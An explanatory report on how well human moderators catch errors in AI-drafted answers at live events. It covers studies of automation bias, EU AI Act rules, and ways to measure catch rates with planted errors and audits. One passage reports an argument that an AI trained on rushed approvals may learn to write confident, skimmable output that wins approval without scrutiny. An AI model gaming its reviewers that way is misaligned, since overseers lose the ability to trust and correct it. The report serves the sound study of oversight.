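An organiser can choose the moderator in advance, which adds no time to the event. Sceptics of AI were the better reviewers in the emissions experiment, although they also rejected more of the correct figures. More than half of the participants hadn't taken the attitude survey, and they performed much like the people who viewed AI favourably. An organiser who doesn't ask about attitudes to AI may therefore pick a fairly trusting reviewer.

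However, people who say they distrust AI can still accept its mistakes. Dolan (2026) gives the example of the Greek teachers who reviewed marks for Goulas and colleagues, in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*. The link that Beck and colleagues found also comes from crowd workers, so it may not hold among staff who know the subject. A pensions specialist who likes AI is probably a better choice than a sceptic who has never read the plan, because catching so many of the errors requires knowing the rules.

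### Warning people about errors

Warning people that the AI can make mistakes takes a few seconds at the start of a session. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments that tested such warnings. Participants looked at pictures of dark and light cells and used the more common colour to decide whether each picture showed a made-up disease. An AI advised them on the first 60 pictures and was wrong on 10, all with the same nearly even mix of colours.

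In the first experiment, with 175 students, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about the AI's accuracy. The other two experiments recruited people online and used a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people gave the AI's wrong answer on the 10 misleading pictures.

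| Experiment | With a warning | Without a warning | Without the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (175 people) | 13% | 29% | not tested |
| Second (198 people) | about 17% | about 30% | not tested |
| Third (243 people) | 32% | 35% | 4% |

The second and third experiments used the same warning, but it made a clear difference only in the second. The third was the most informative because it included a group that worked without the AI. That group made the error on 4% of the misleading pictures, so most of the errors in the other groups came from following the AI. The warning prevented few of those errors.

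Telling people how often the AI is wrong, rather than how often it is right, may help them catch more errors. Students who read "80% correct" followed 20% of the wrong advice, and those who read "20% wrong" followed 13%, though that gap could be due to chance. In the first experiment, the wording made no difference to accuracy on the pictures where the AI was right, so it didn't seem to make people reject correct answers. An organiser loses nothing by describing a tool as wrong three times in 100 instead of 97% accurate.

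Warnings may fail because people already know that the AI makes mistakes but can't tell which answers are wrong. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people with AI advice said they had noticed errors. They estimated its error rate at about 20%, close to the true 16.7%. Seeing errors didn't make people more careful in the emissions task either. Beck and colleagues made the AI's first three figures all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, and this had no clear effect on how participants did on the next seven.

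The picture task moved at close to the pace of a busy live session. In the last two experiments, participants took 13 to 14 minutes on average for 85 pictures, or about 10 seconds each, including the time for instructions. But judging colours is much simpler than checking an answer about pensions, and anyone who looked carefully at the pictures could see the right answer. A general warning is even less useful to a moderator who can't tell from the draft that it is wrong.

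### Arguments for both answers, and research after reading the draft

Another remedy is to make reviewers consider that the opposite answer might be true. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Confirmation bias* with 192 people, who each answered four difficult two-choice questions on law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone discussed the questions with a chatbot that had answered three of the four correctly when the researchers tested it beforehand. Half of the participants first read the chatbot's arguments for both answers.

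People who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. On the questions the chatbot got wrong, people who read both arguments did better, although the researchers hadn't planned that comparison. In the DeepMind experiment, raters shown two opposing fact-checks also avoided over-relying on the AI, but the fact-checks didn't help when the AI was right. The fact-checks contained twice as much text as any other display, and raters may have ignored them.

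Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the chatbot had got wrong. In 40 of those 72 cases, they had got the chatbot to contradict itself, worked out the answer from several of its replies, or both. In another 20, the chatbot had switched to the right answer during the conversation. A moderator could question the AI in the same way, for example by asking whether someone who works 15 hours a week can join the plan. But participants took about seven minutes per question, which is far too long for most live sessions.

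In a second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people web access and more time. They paid 106 freelancers to research 48 questions each, for about 20 minutes per question, after reading an answer from OpenAI's GPT-4. Half of the freelancers also received a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written. Freelancers with the list were right 73% of the time, and those without it were right 74% of the time. Experts had judged only about 40% of the suggestions likely to help.

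Doing their own research made people more confident in the AI's answers even when the answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence for what one already believes. A moderator who has just read "All employees can join from 1 January" might search the plan for "1 January", find it, and approve the draft without reading the next paragraph, which excludes some part-time staff. Searching for "part time", the words used in the question, would be a better test and take no longer.

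Another ten people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time, about the same as the others. Two of the ten scored higher than all 106 freelancers who saw the AI's answers, and two scored lower than almost all of the freelancers. Ten people are too few to show whether the AI's answers held the best researchers back.

### Deciding before seeing the draft

Cognitive forcing is meant to prevent over-reliance on AI. The original evidence for it comes from *To trust or to think*, a 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) reports that forcing reduced over-reliance compared with ordinary AI explanations. But people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome, so moderators who can switch such a feature off may well do so.

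Later results are mixed. In the *AI Watchdog* experiment, 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of the AI's recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. Schlicker and colleagues found that deciding first also didn't help doctors and students classify heart recordings. But when Swaroop and colleagues gave people the alien puzzles under time pressure, people followed less of the bad advice when they answered first.

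The tasks may explain the difference. The puzzles came with rules that anyone could use to work out the right medicine, so people who answered first had good reason to keep their answer. People judging a faint heartbeat or a patient's future behaviour had no such rules, so they had less reason to keep their answer when the AI disagreed. If so, deciding first should help a moderator who has the pension plan open more than one who answers from memory.

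It also added 14 seconds to each timed puzzle. If it added as much to a 45-second check, a moderator could check at most 61 answers an hour instead of 80, which is barely enough when 60 arrive.

Prompts that make people question an answer they have already seen are another form of forcing. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for writing tasks. Some had to identify the plan's assumptions, some had to consider what would happen if a step changed, some did both, and some did neither. The question about assumptions reduced over-reliance most and didn't increase mental effort. Participants found the "what if" question more helpful, so asking moderators which prompt they prefer is a poor way to choose one.

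A moderator could ask what the draft takes for granted. For example, the answer "All employees can join" assumes that the plan treats part-time and full-time staff alike, which the moderator can check. But reading a two-sentence draft is different from reviewing a long plan, and moderators won't answer the same question carefully 60 times an hour. It makes more sense to ask it only for answers about eligibility, money or safety.

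### Adding more people

Taking a majority vote produced one of the largest gains in the DeepMind experiments. In the round with quotations, individual raters were right 75.1% of the time on the escalated sentences, and the majority vote was right 84.5% of the time.

Majority voting cancels out mistakes that reviewers don't share. If five reviewers were each right 75% of the time and their mistakes were unrelated, their majority vote would be right about 90% of the time. The actual majority vote, with about five votes per sentence, was less accurate than that, probably because some sentences misled most of the raters. If all the moderators learned about the pension plan from last year's brochure, adding more moderators who read the same brochure won't correct an outdated rule.

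As the blood-cell experiment showed, voting doesn't help with errors that most people miss. It is safer to let any one moderator hold an answer for those errors.

Five people who each spend 45 seconds on a draft use almost four minutes of staff time. If they work at the same time, the audience needn't wait much longer than it would for one person, but each moderator has to keep up with the whole queue. Few events can spare five moderators. With two, giving each half of the queue will shorten the wait more than having both check every answer. An organiser could ask for a second opinion only on answers that could do serious harm.

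### Adding a second AI

A second AI can read every draft without using any of the moderator's time. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) measured how many planted errors AI reviewers catch. Litvak put 100 errors into 10 psychology papers, some by changing the text and some by deleting parts of it, and ran the papers through general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, as well as two commercial reviewing tools.

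The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the general-purpose models found 91, and adding the two commercial tools raised the total to 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. An organiser who wants a second AI should therefore choose a different model from the one that writes the drafts.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, for example, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers reported all their measures. A draft that leaves out a waiting period has the same kind of error. Giving the second AI the pension plan should help, but perhaps not enough. Litvak cites AbsenceBench, a test in which models were bad at finding deletions even when they had both the original and the edited document.

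A second AI mainly changes which wrong answers the moderator sees. In the earlier example, the AI gave 20 wrong answers, and the system escalated 10 of them to the moderator, who caught six. If a second AI flagged 71% of the 20, the moderator would see about 14 and, at the same catch rate, catch eight or nine. If several AIs together flagged 93%, the moderator would see 18 or 19 and catch about 11.

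Those figures hold only if the moderator doesn't get too many false alarms, which Litvak didn't measure. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and found 71 planted errors, about seven comments for each error found. Many of the other comments may concern real faults in the original papers, but Litvak also reports that models often raise illogical or invented objections. If a second AI wrongly flagged 20% of the 180 right answers at the pension meeting, the moderator would have to check 36 of them, which would take 27 minutes of a one-hour session at 45 seconds each.

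The catch rate could be higher or lower for a short answer about pensions, which is much simpler than a psychology paper. An AI judged whether each comment matched a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper, so a trial would be cheap. An organiser could run the second AI on questions and answers from past meetings and count the errors it finds and the correct answers it flags.

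### Changes that fit a review lasting seconds

Staff can do much of the checking before the session. Fact-checkers at Full Fact, for example, keep a document of claims they have already researched. For the pension meeting, staff could list the likely questions, each with the relevant passage, its exceptions and the date of the document. The entry for part-time staff would give the minimum of 20 hours a week. A moderator could then quickly form their own answer by reading the question and its entry before the AI's draft.

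The list also shortens the queue if it makes checking faster. If it cuts the average check from 45 seconds to 30, a moderator can check up to 120 answers an hour instead of 80. When 60 answers arrive each hour, the average time to a decision then falls from three minutes to one. The list has to be current, or moderators will approve outdated drafts that match it.

A broadcast delay keeps an approved answer off the screen for a fixed time. Even a few seconds would let the moderator take back a mistaken click, as some participants could in Fleck and Mitroff's search for rare tools. With a five-second delay, the audience would see each answer five seconds later, but the moderator could still check just as many answers.

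Giving the moderator longer to decide is riskier if the system publishes undecided drafts when time runs out. With a two-minute limit and 45-second checks, the earlier queueing model predicts that about 26% of drafts would still be undecided when 40 arrive each hour, and about 51% when 60 arrive. The system should therefore hold those drafts until the moderator decides. A delay can absorb a short burst of questions, but it doesn't let the moderator check more answers per hour.

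Moderators also need a rule for drafts they can't settle in time. Suppose that showing a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as holding back a right one, and that the draft has a probability *p* of being wrong. On average, holding it does less harm if *p* × *k* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means

*p* > 1/(1 + *k*).

If a wrong answer does ten times as much harm as a missing one, the moderator should hold any draft with more than about a 9% chance of being wrong. In the DeepMind experiment, 39.5% of the verdicts the system left to people were wrong. At that error rate, holding is the better default if a wrong answer does more than about 1.5 times as much harm as a missing one.

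Moderators can't estimate these probabilities reliably in a few seconds, so they need a simpler rule. For answers about eligibility, money or safety, a moderator could approve a draft only after finding a passage that supports it, and otherwise click "hold", which should take no more effort than approving. The employee could then see a message saying that an answer will follow by email.

None of these experiments tested a broadcast delay or a hold rule, so the case for both relies on arithmetic and results from other tasks. An organiser who tries them should count how many held drafts were correct. If nearly all were, the rule is making people wait for little benefit, and the moderator will probably start to ignore it.

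## How can an organisation show that its human review works?

An organisation can show that its review works by putting known errors in the moderator's queue and by checking a sample of the answers the audience saw. European law does not require either method. Its two main rules on human review require a suitable process and a responsible person, but they set no minimum catch rate.

### What European law requires

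Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, overrule it and stop it (European Commission, *Article 14*). They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article names explicitly. Awareness may not achieve much, since warning people about AI errors barely helped them in Vicente and Matute's largest experiment.

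These duties don't apply yet. EU lawmakers postponed them in July 2026, days before the first deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Article 113*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. *EU AI Omnibus*, a summary of the changes, lists recruitment, employee evaluation and access to education among the Annex III uses. An AI that scores applicants during a live recruitment event is probably high-risk, but one that answers general questions at a staff meeting probably isn't.

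Article 50(4) has applied since 2 August 2026 and is more relevant to live events. It requires organisations to disclose that an AI wrote a text if they publish it to inform the public on matters of public interest. The European Commission's *Article 50* includes an exception for text that has had human review or editorial control, if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it.

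Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines on the article, text counts as published when a fairly large and open-ended number of unrelated people can read it. Text on a company's internal network doesn't count. Public interest covers subjects such as politics, public health and consumer safety. The table applies these definitions to five live uses, none of which comes from the guidelines.

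| Live use | Article 14 (high-risk systems) | Article 50(4) (disclosure) |
|---|---|---|
| Written answers at an internal pension meeting | Probably not | No, because the text is internal |
| Written answers at a health agency's open webinar | Probably not | Yes, unless the exception applies |
| Answer about a dress's colour in a shopping show | No | No, because it only describes a product |
| Answer about nuts in a food product in a shopping show | Probably not | Possibly, because it concerns consumer safety |
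| Scores for applicants at a live recruitment event | Probably, from December 2027 | No, if only the recruiters see them |

Under the guidelines, human review means that someone with relevant knowledge deliberately examines the substance of the text and, at a minimum, checks the facts. A spelling check, an automated review or a cursory approval, such as a moderator clicking "approve" on a plausible draft, doesn't meet the conditions for the exception. The exception lapses if an AI makes a substantive change after the review, as a tool might when it shortens an approved answer to fit the screen. The organisation must also publish who holds editorial responsibility and how to contact them.

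Organisations that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice commit to having a policy for human review before publication, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Breaking the rules can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains. An organiser who doubts that 45 seconds is long enough for a real fact-check can label the answers as AI-written instead of relying on the exception. This meets the disclosure duty but doesn't make the answers more accurate.

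### Is approval a safeguard?

Some critics think requiring a person's approval can make matters worse. Green (2022) argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* that such rules give a false sense of security, because people often can't do the checking the rules assume. A government agency can then adopt a faulty system and point to the human overseer when someone objects. Green would require agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, and to get democratic approval, before they adopt the system.

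Green wrote about government decisions, but a company could use a moderator in the same way. It might buy an assistant that is wrong 10% of the time and tell staff not to worry because "a person checks every answer". If that person catches a third of the errors, as the doctors in Biro and colleagues' study did, nearly 7% of the answers shown will still be wrong.

The moderator may also take the blame for the AI's errors. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how people can hold a human operator responsible for a failure the operator had little power to prevent. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. MIT Technology Review reports that after one autopilot accident Elish discusses, investigators blamed both poor system design and insufficient pilot training, but the public blamed the pilots.

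A moderator's log can produce the same result. It might record that the moderator approved "All employees can join from 1 January" at 10:42, but probably not that 40 other drafts were waiting, that nobody had supplied the current pension plan, or that a manager had chosen the confidence threshold.

Another objection, made by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, is that people who oversee AI agents gradually lose the skills and attention they need to do it. Agents carry out many steps on their own and ask for approval along the way, often faster than anyone can follow. If developers then train the system on those approvals, each bad plan that a tired person approves counts as a success. The system may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that win approval without careful reading.

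This is a position paper, and some of its evidence comes from people's own accounts of their work. A two-sentence draft about pensions is also much easier to follow than an agent's plan. But the point about training still applies. An organiser should ask whether the vendor uses moderators' approvals to improve the AI, because every wrong answer that a moderator approves would then teach the AI that the answer was good.

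Eric Brandwine, a vice-president at Amazon Security, told The Register in June 2026 that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job" (quoted in The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*). He compared them to nurses who stop responding to alarms after weeks of false ones. Amazon's alternative is to record which person each agent is working for and hold that person responsible, even when nobody approves the individual steps.

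Brandwine argues from experience and analogy, and gives no measurements of how fast people decline. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, points out that Amazon sells AI agents, and that customers can run more of them if nobody has to approve each action. Still, something similar happened among the software reviewers studied by He and colleagues, who increasingly approved changes without comment as their workload grew.

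Defenders of human review reply that it has other purposes besides catching errors. Someone has to be accountable for what the audience reads, and a named moderator or editor gives people someone to complain to. A moderator may also know things that aren't in any document, such as that the company will change its pension provider next month, or that the person asking has just lost their job.

Accountability is a good reason to name a responsible person, but a weaker reason to make a moderator click on every draft. An organisation can name someone without requiring that click, as Amazon does. If the named person cannot slow the session or change the threshold, the arrangement is the one Elish warns about. The responsible person should therefore be whoever controls the pace and the threshold, which will often be the organiser.

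Local knowledge is a better reason to have a person read the drafts. In the study by Shi and colleagues, unaided people were right about more than a third of the items that the AI got wrong, so people do have knowledge that an AI lacks. But this helps only if they still use that knowledge after seeing the AI's answer. An organisation can test this by giving its moderators questions that depend on local knowledge.

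### Why approvals and review times don't measure the catch rate

Most moderation tools can count approvals but, as with Caddy on the advice line, the same count is compatible with very different catch rates. A rising count is just as hard to interpret. Suppose 100 of 1,000 drafts are wrong in one quarter, and the moderator stops 60 of them and approves the other 940 drafts, with no false rejections. If the moderator approves 970 of 1,000 drafts in the next quarter, the count alone doesn't show whether the drafts improved or the moderator missed more errors.

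The rise to 970 approvals could mean that the AI improved or that the moderator became less careful. If only 50 drafts were wrong and the moderator still caught 60% of them, the moderator would stop 30 drafts and approve 970, and 20 wrong drafts would reach the audience. If 100 drafts were still wrong but the moderator caught only 30% of them, the moderator would also stop 30 and approve 970, but 70 wrong drafts would reach the audience.

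Review times are also an unreliable sign of how carefully a moderator checked a draft. A moderator may approve a draft in five seconds because they know the pension plan by heart, or take a minute because they are answering a colleague's message. In Beck and colleagues' experiment with emissions figures, people spent almost exactly as long on wrong figures as on right ones.

An organiser can still use these records to decide when to investigate. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or that take no longer when the material gets harder. They also suggest recording how often reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise.

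A record of whether the moderator opened the source may be more useful than a record of how long they took. The AI reviewers Lijo tested, for example, missed wrong figures only when they hadn't looked up the data. But a person can open a source without reading it, and will have a reason to do so if managers start counting how many sources each moderator opens. Managers could also use these records to judge moderators' performance, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance.

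### Measuring the catch rate with planted errors

The organiser can plant errors to get drafts that they know are wrong, which the log lacks. For the pension meeting, staff could take 20 correct answers from earlier meetings and change one fact in each, so that "at least 20 hours a week" becomes "at least 8 hours a week". The software would put these drafts in the queue with invented questions. It must keep them off the audience's screen, even if the moderator approves them.

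If the moderator stops 14 of the 20, the measured catch rate is 70%. But 20 is a small number, and the same moderator might easily have stopped 12 or 16 of a different set. A 95% confidence interval shows how much uncertainty this leaves. If *p* is the share caught, *n* is the number planted and *z* is 1.96, a standard formula, the Wilson interval, gives the two ends as

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*).

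If a moderator catches 14 of 20 errors, the interval for the catch rate runs from about 48% to 85%. If the AI then gives 20 wrong answers and the moderator sees them all, three would reach the audience at a catch rate of 85%, and about ten at 48%. The test rules out a moderator who catches almost nothing, but it can't distinguish a good moderator from a mediocre one.

| Planted errors | Caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
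|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 14 | 70% | 48–85% |
| 50 | 35 | 70% | 56–81% |
| 100 | 70 | 70% | 60–78% |
| 200 | 140 | 70% | 63–76% |

Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many planted errors. The width matters most when an organiser wants to know whether a change has helped. If the moderator catches 14 of 20 errors before the change and 17 of 20 afterwards, the second interval is 64% to 95%. It overlaps heavily with the first, so the improvement could easily be luck.

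The formula assumes that each planted error is a separate test of the same ability. If ten of the 20 errors are wrong dates, the result mostly shows how well the moderator checks dates. If four moderators saw five errors each, the result describes the group, and one of them may be catching almost nothing. In both cases, the interval understates the uncertainty about future sessions.

The organiser also needs to count false rejections by checking how many of the other drafts the moderator blocked and whether those drafts were correct.

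### How planted errors can mislead

Planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Lijo gives this as a limitation of the experiment with AI reviewers. When the wrong figure belonged to another company in the same brief, the same number appeared twice, and the reviewers caught 89% of these errors, compared with between 44% and 67% of the other kinds. Staff who invent errors for a pension test may likewise produce ones that look odd on the page, while the AI's own mistakes read smoothly.

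The best material is therefore errors that the AI has made, with the details changed so that moderators don't recognise them. These should include some that moderators missed, because a set made up only of errors they caught would be too easy. The set should contain missing conditions and outdated rules as well as wrong numbers, in roughly the proportions in which the AI produces them.

Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people tend to miss a larger share of errors when they are rare. If an AI gives 200 answers in a meeting and four are wrong, the error rate is 2%. Adding 20 planted errors raises it to 11%, which may make the moderator more alert than usual. Adding one per meeting raises it only to 2.5%, but it then takes 20 meetings to plant 20 errors. A company that holds four staff meetings a year would have to test moderators in rehearsals, with past questions arriving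 at a realistic speed. People may try harder in a rehearsal they know is a test, so the result is probably closer to the moderator's best performance than to their usual one.

The test also takes the moderator's time. At 45 seconds each, 20 planted drafts take 15 minutes. In a busy session, that could delay real answers or lead the moderator to rush them.

Moderators should know that the organisation plants errors, but not when. Secret tests would damage trust once someone discovered them. After the session, the organiser should tell the moderator which drafts contained planted errors. Otherwise, a moderator who approved "at least 8 hours a week" might remember it as the rule. Telling the moderator also provides feedback on their work, which moderators rarely get.

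Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or more training. These responses make more sense than discipline if the cause is fatigue or too long a queue. If several moderators miss the same error, the organiser should first check whether they could search the plan easily and had time to do so.

### Re-checking answers after the session

Planted errors can't show how moderators handle the AI's own mistakes, so the organiser also needs to have a knowledgeable person judge a random sample of real drafts from past sessions. That person needs the sources and plenty of time.

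Whoever does the check shouldn't know whether the moderator approved, edited or rejected each draft, because they may anchor on that decision, as the Greek teachers did on an existing mark. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people who oversee an AI shouldn't benefit when its output is approved. By the same reasoning, the moderator and the vendor are poor choices to do the check.

Checking only the approved answers isn't enough to calculate a catch rate. Suppose a moderator reviewed 400 drafts over several meetings, approved 360 unchanged and corrected or rejected 40. The checker examines the original drafts of all 40 and finds that 24 were wrong. The other 16 were right, so the moderator shouldn't have blocked them or changed their meaning. The checker then examines a random 90 of the 360 approved drafts and finds four errors. At that rate, all 360 contain about 16 errors, which gives

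catch rate = 24 / (24 + 16) = 60%.

The estimate is uncertain mostly because the sample contained only four errors. The 95% interval for the number of errors in the approved drafts is about six to 39, so the catch rate could be from about 38% to 79%. Checking all 360 drafts would remove that uncertainty, but at five minutes each it would take 30 hours, compared with seven and a half for the sample.

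The calculation also assumes that the moderator's corrections were correct. A moderator who changes "8 hours" to "12 hours" when the rule is 20 has noticed an error but still shown the audience a wrong answer. The checker therefore needs to look at the final text as well as the original draft.

The checker will miss some errors too, as both people marking the dictated notes for Zhou and colleagues did. As Lijo points out, an audit that misses the same share of errors under two procedures will understate the difference between them but can't create one. If an old procedure lets errors through in 8% of answers and a new one in 4%, and the checker misses a quarter of the errors in each, the audit will show 6% and 3%. The organiser would underestimate both rates but still choose the better procedure.

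If the check happens on the same day, the organiser can also send a correction to everyone who saw a wrong answer, before an employee acts on that answer.

### Checking answers the moderator never saw

With selective review, the organiser also has to sample the answers that the AI released without review, because errors the AI is confident about never reach the moderator. Suppose the AI gives 2,000 answers over ten meetings. It escalates 400, and a later check finds that 100 of those drafts were wrong. Staff also check a random 160 of the 1,600 unreviewed answers and find ten errors, which suggests about 100 errors among the 1,600. The AI therefore escalated about half of its roughly 200 errors.

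That estimate is also rough, because the 1,600 unread answers could plausibly contain from 55 to 178 errors. The share of errors escalated could therefore be between 36% and 65%. Checking more of the answers about eligibility, money and safety would give a better estimate where errors do the most harm. Staff would then need to estimate the error rate separately for each kind of question before combining the results, or the extra checks would distort the total.

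If staff check 60 unread answers and find no errors, the true error rate could still be almost 5%. Under the rule that Lijo uses, the number of answers needed to show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below a given limit is about three divided by that limit, and all of them must be correct. For a limit of 1%, that is about 300 answers. The checked answers must also be of the same kind as those the error rate is meant to describe, so 300 correct replies about when the recording will be available are no evidence about answers on part-time staff and pensions.

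The organiser should also sample the questions that the AI rejected or merged. An employee whose question disappeared has no wrong answer to report and may assume that the speaker ran out of time.

Together, these checks show what share of the AI's wrong answers reaches the audience, which is the figure that matters most to them. Suppose 200 of 2,000 answers are wrong, half of those are escalated to the moderator, and the moderator catches 70% of the wrong answers escalated. About 130 wrong answers would then reach the screen, including 100 the moderator never saw and 30 the moderator approved. If the organisation reported only the 70%, it would describe its moderator accurately but leave out that the audience still sees 65% of the AI's errors.
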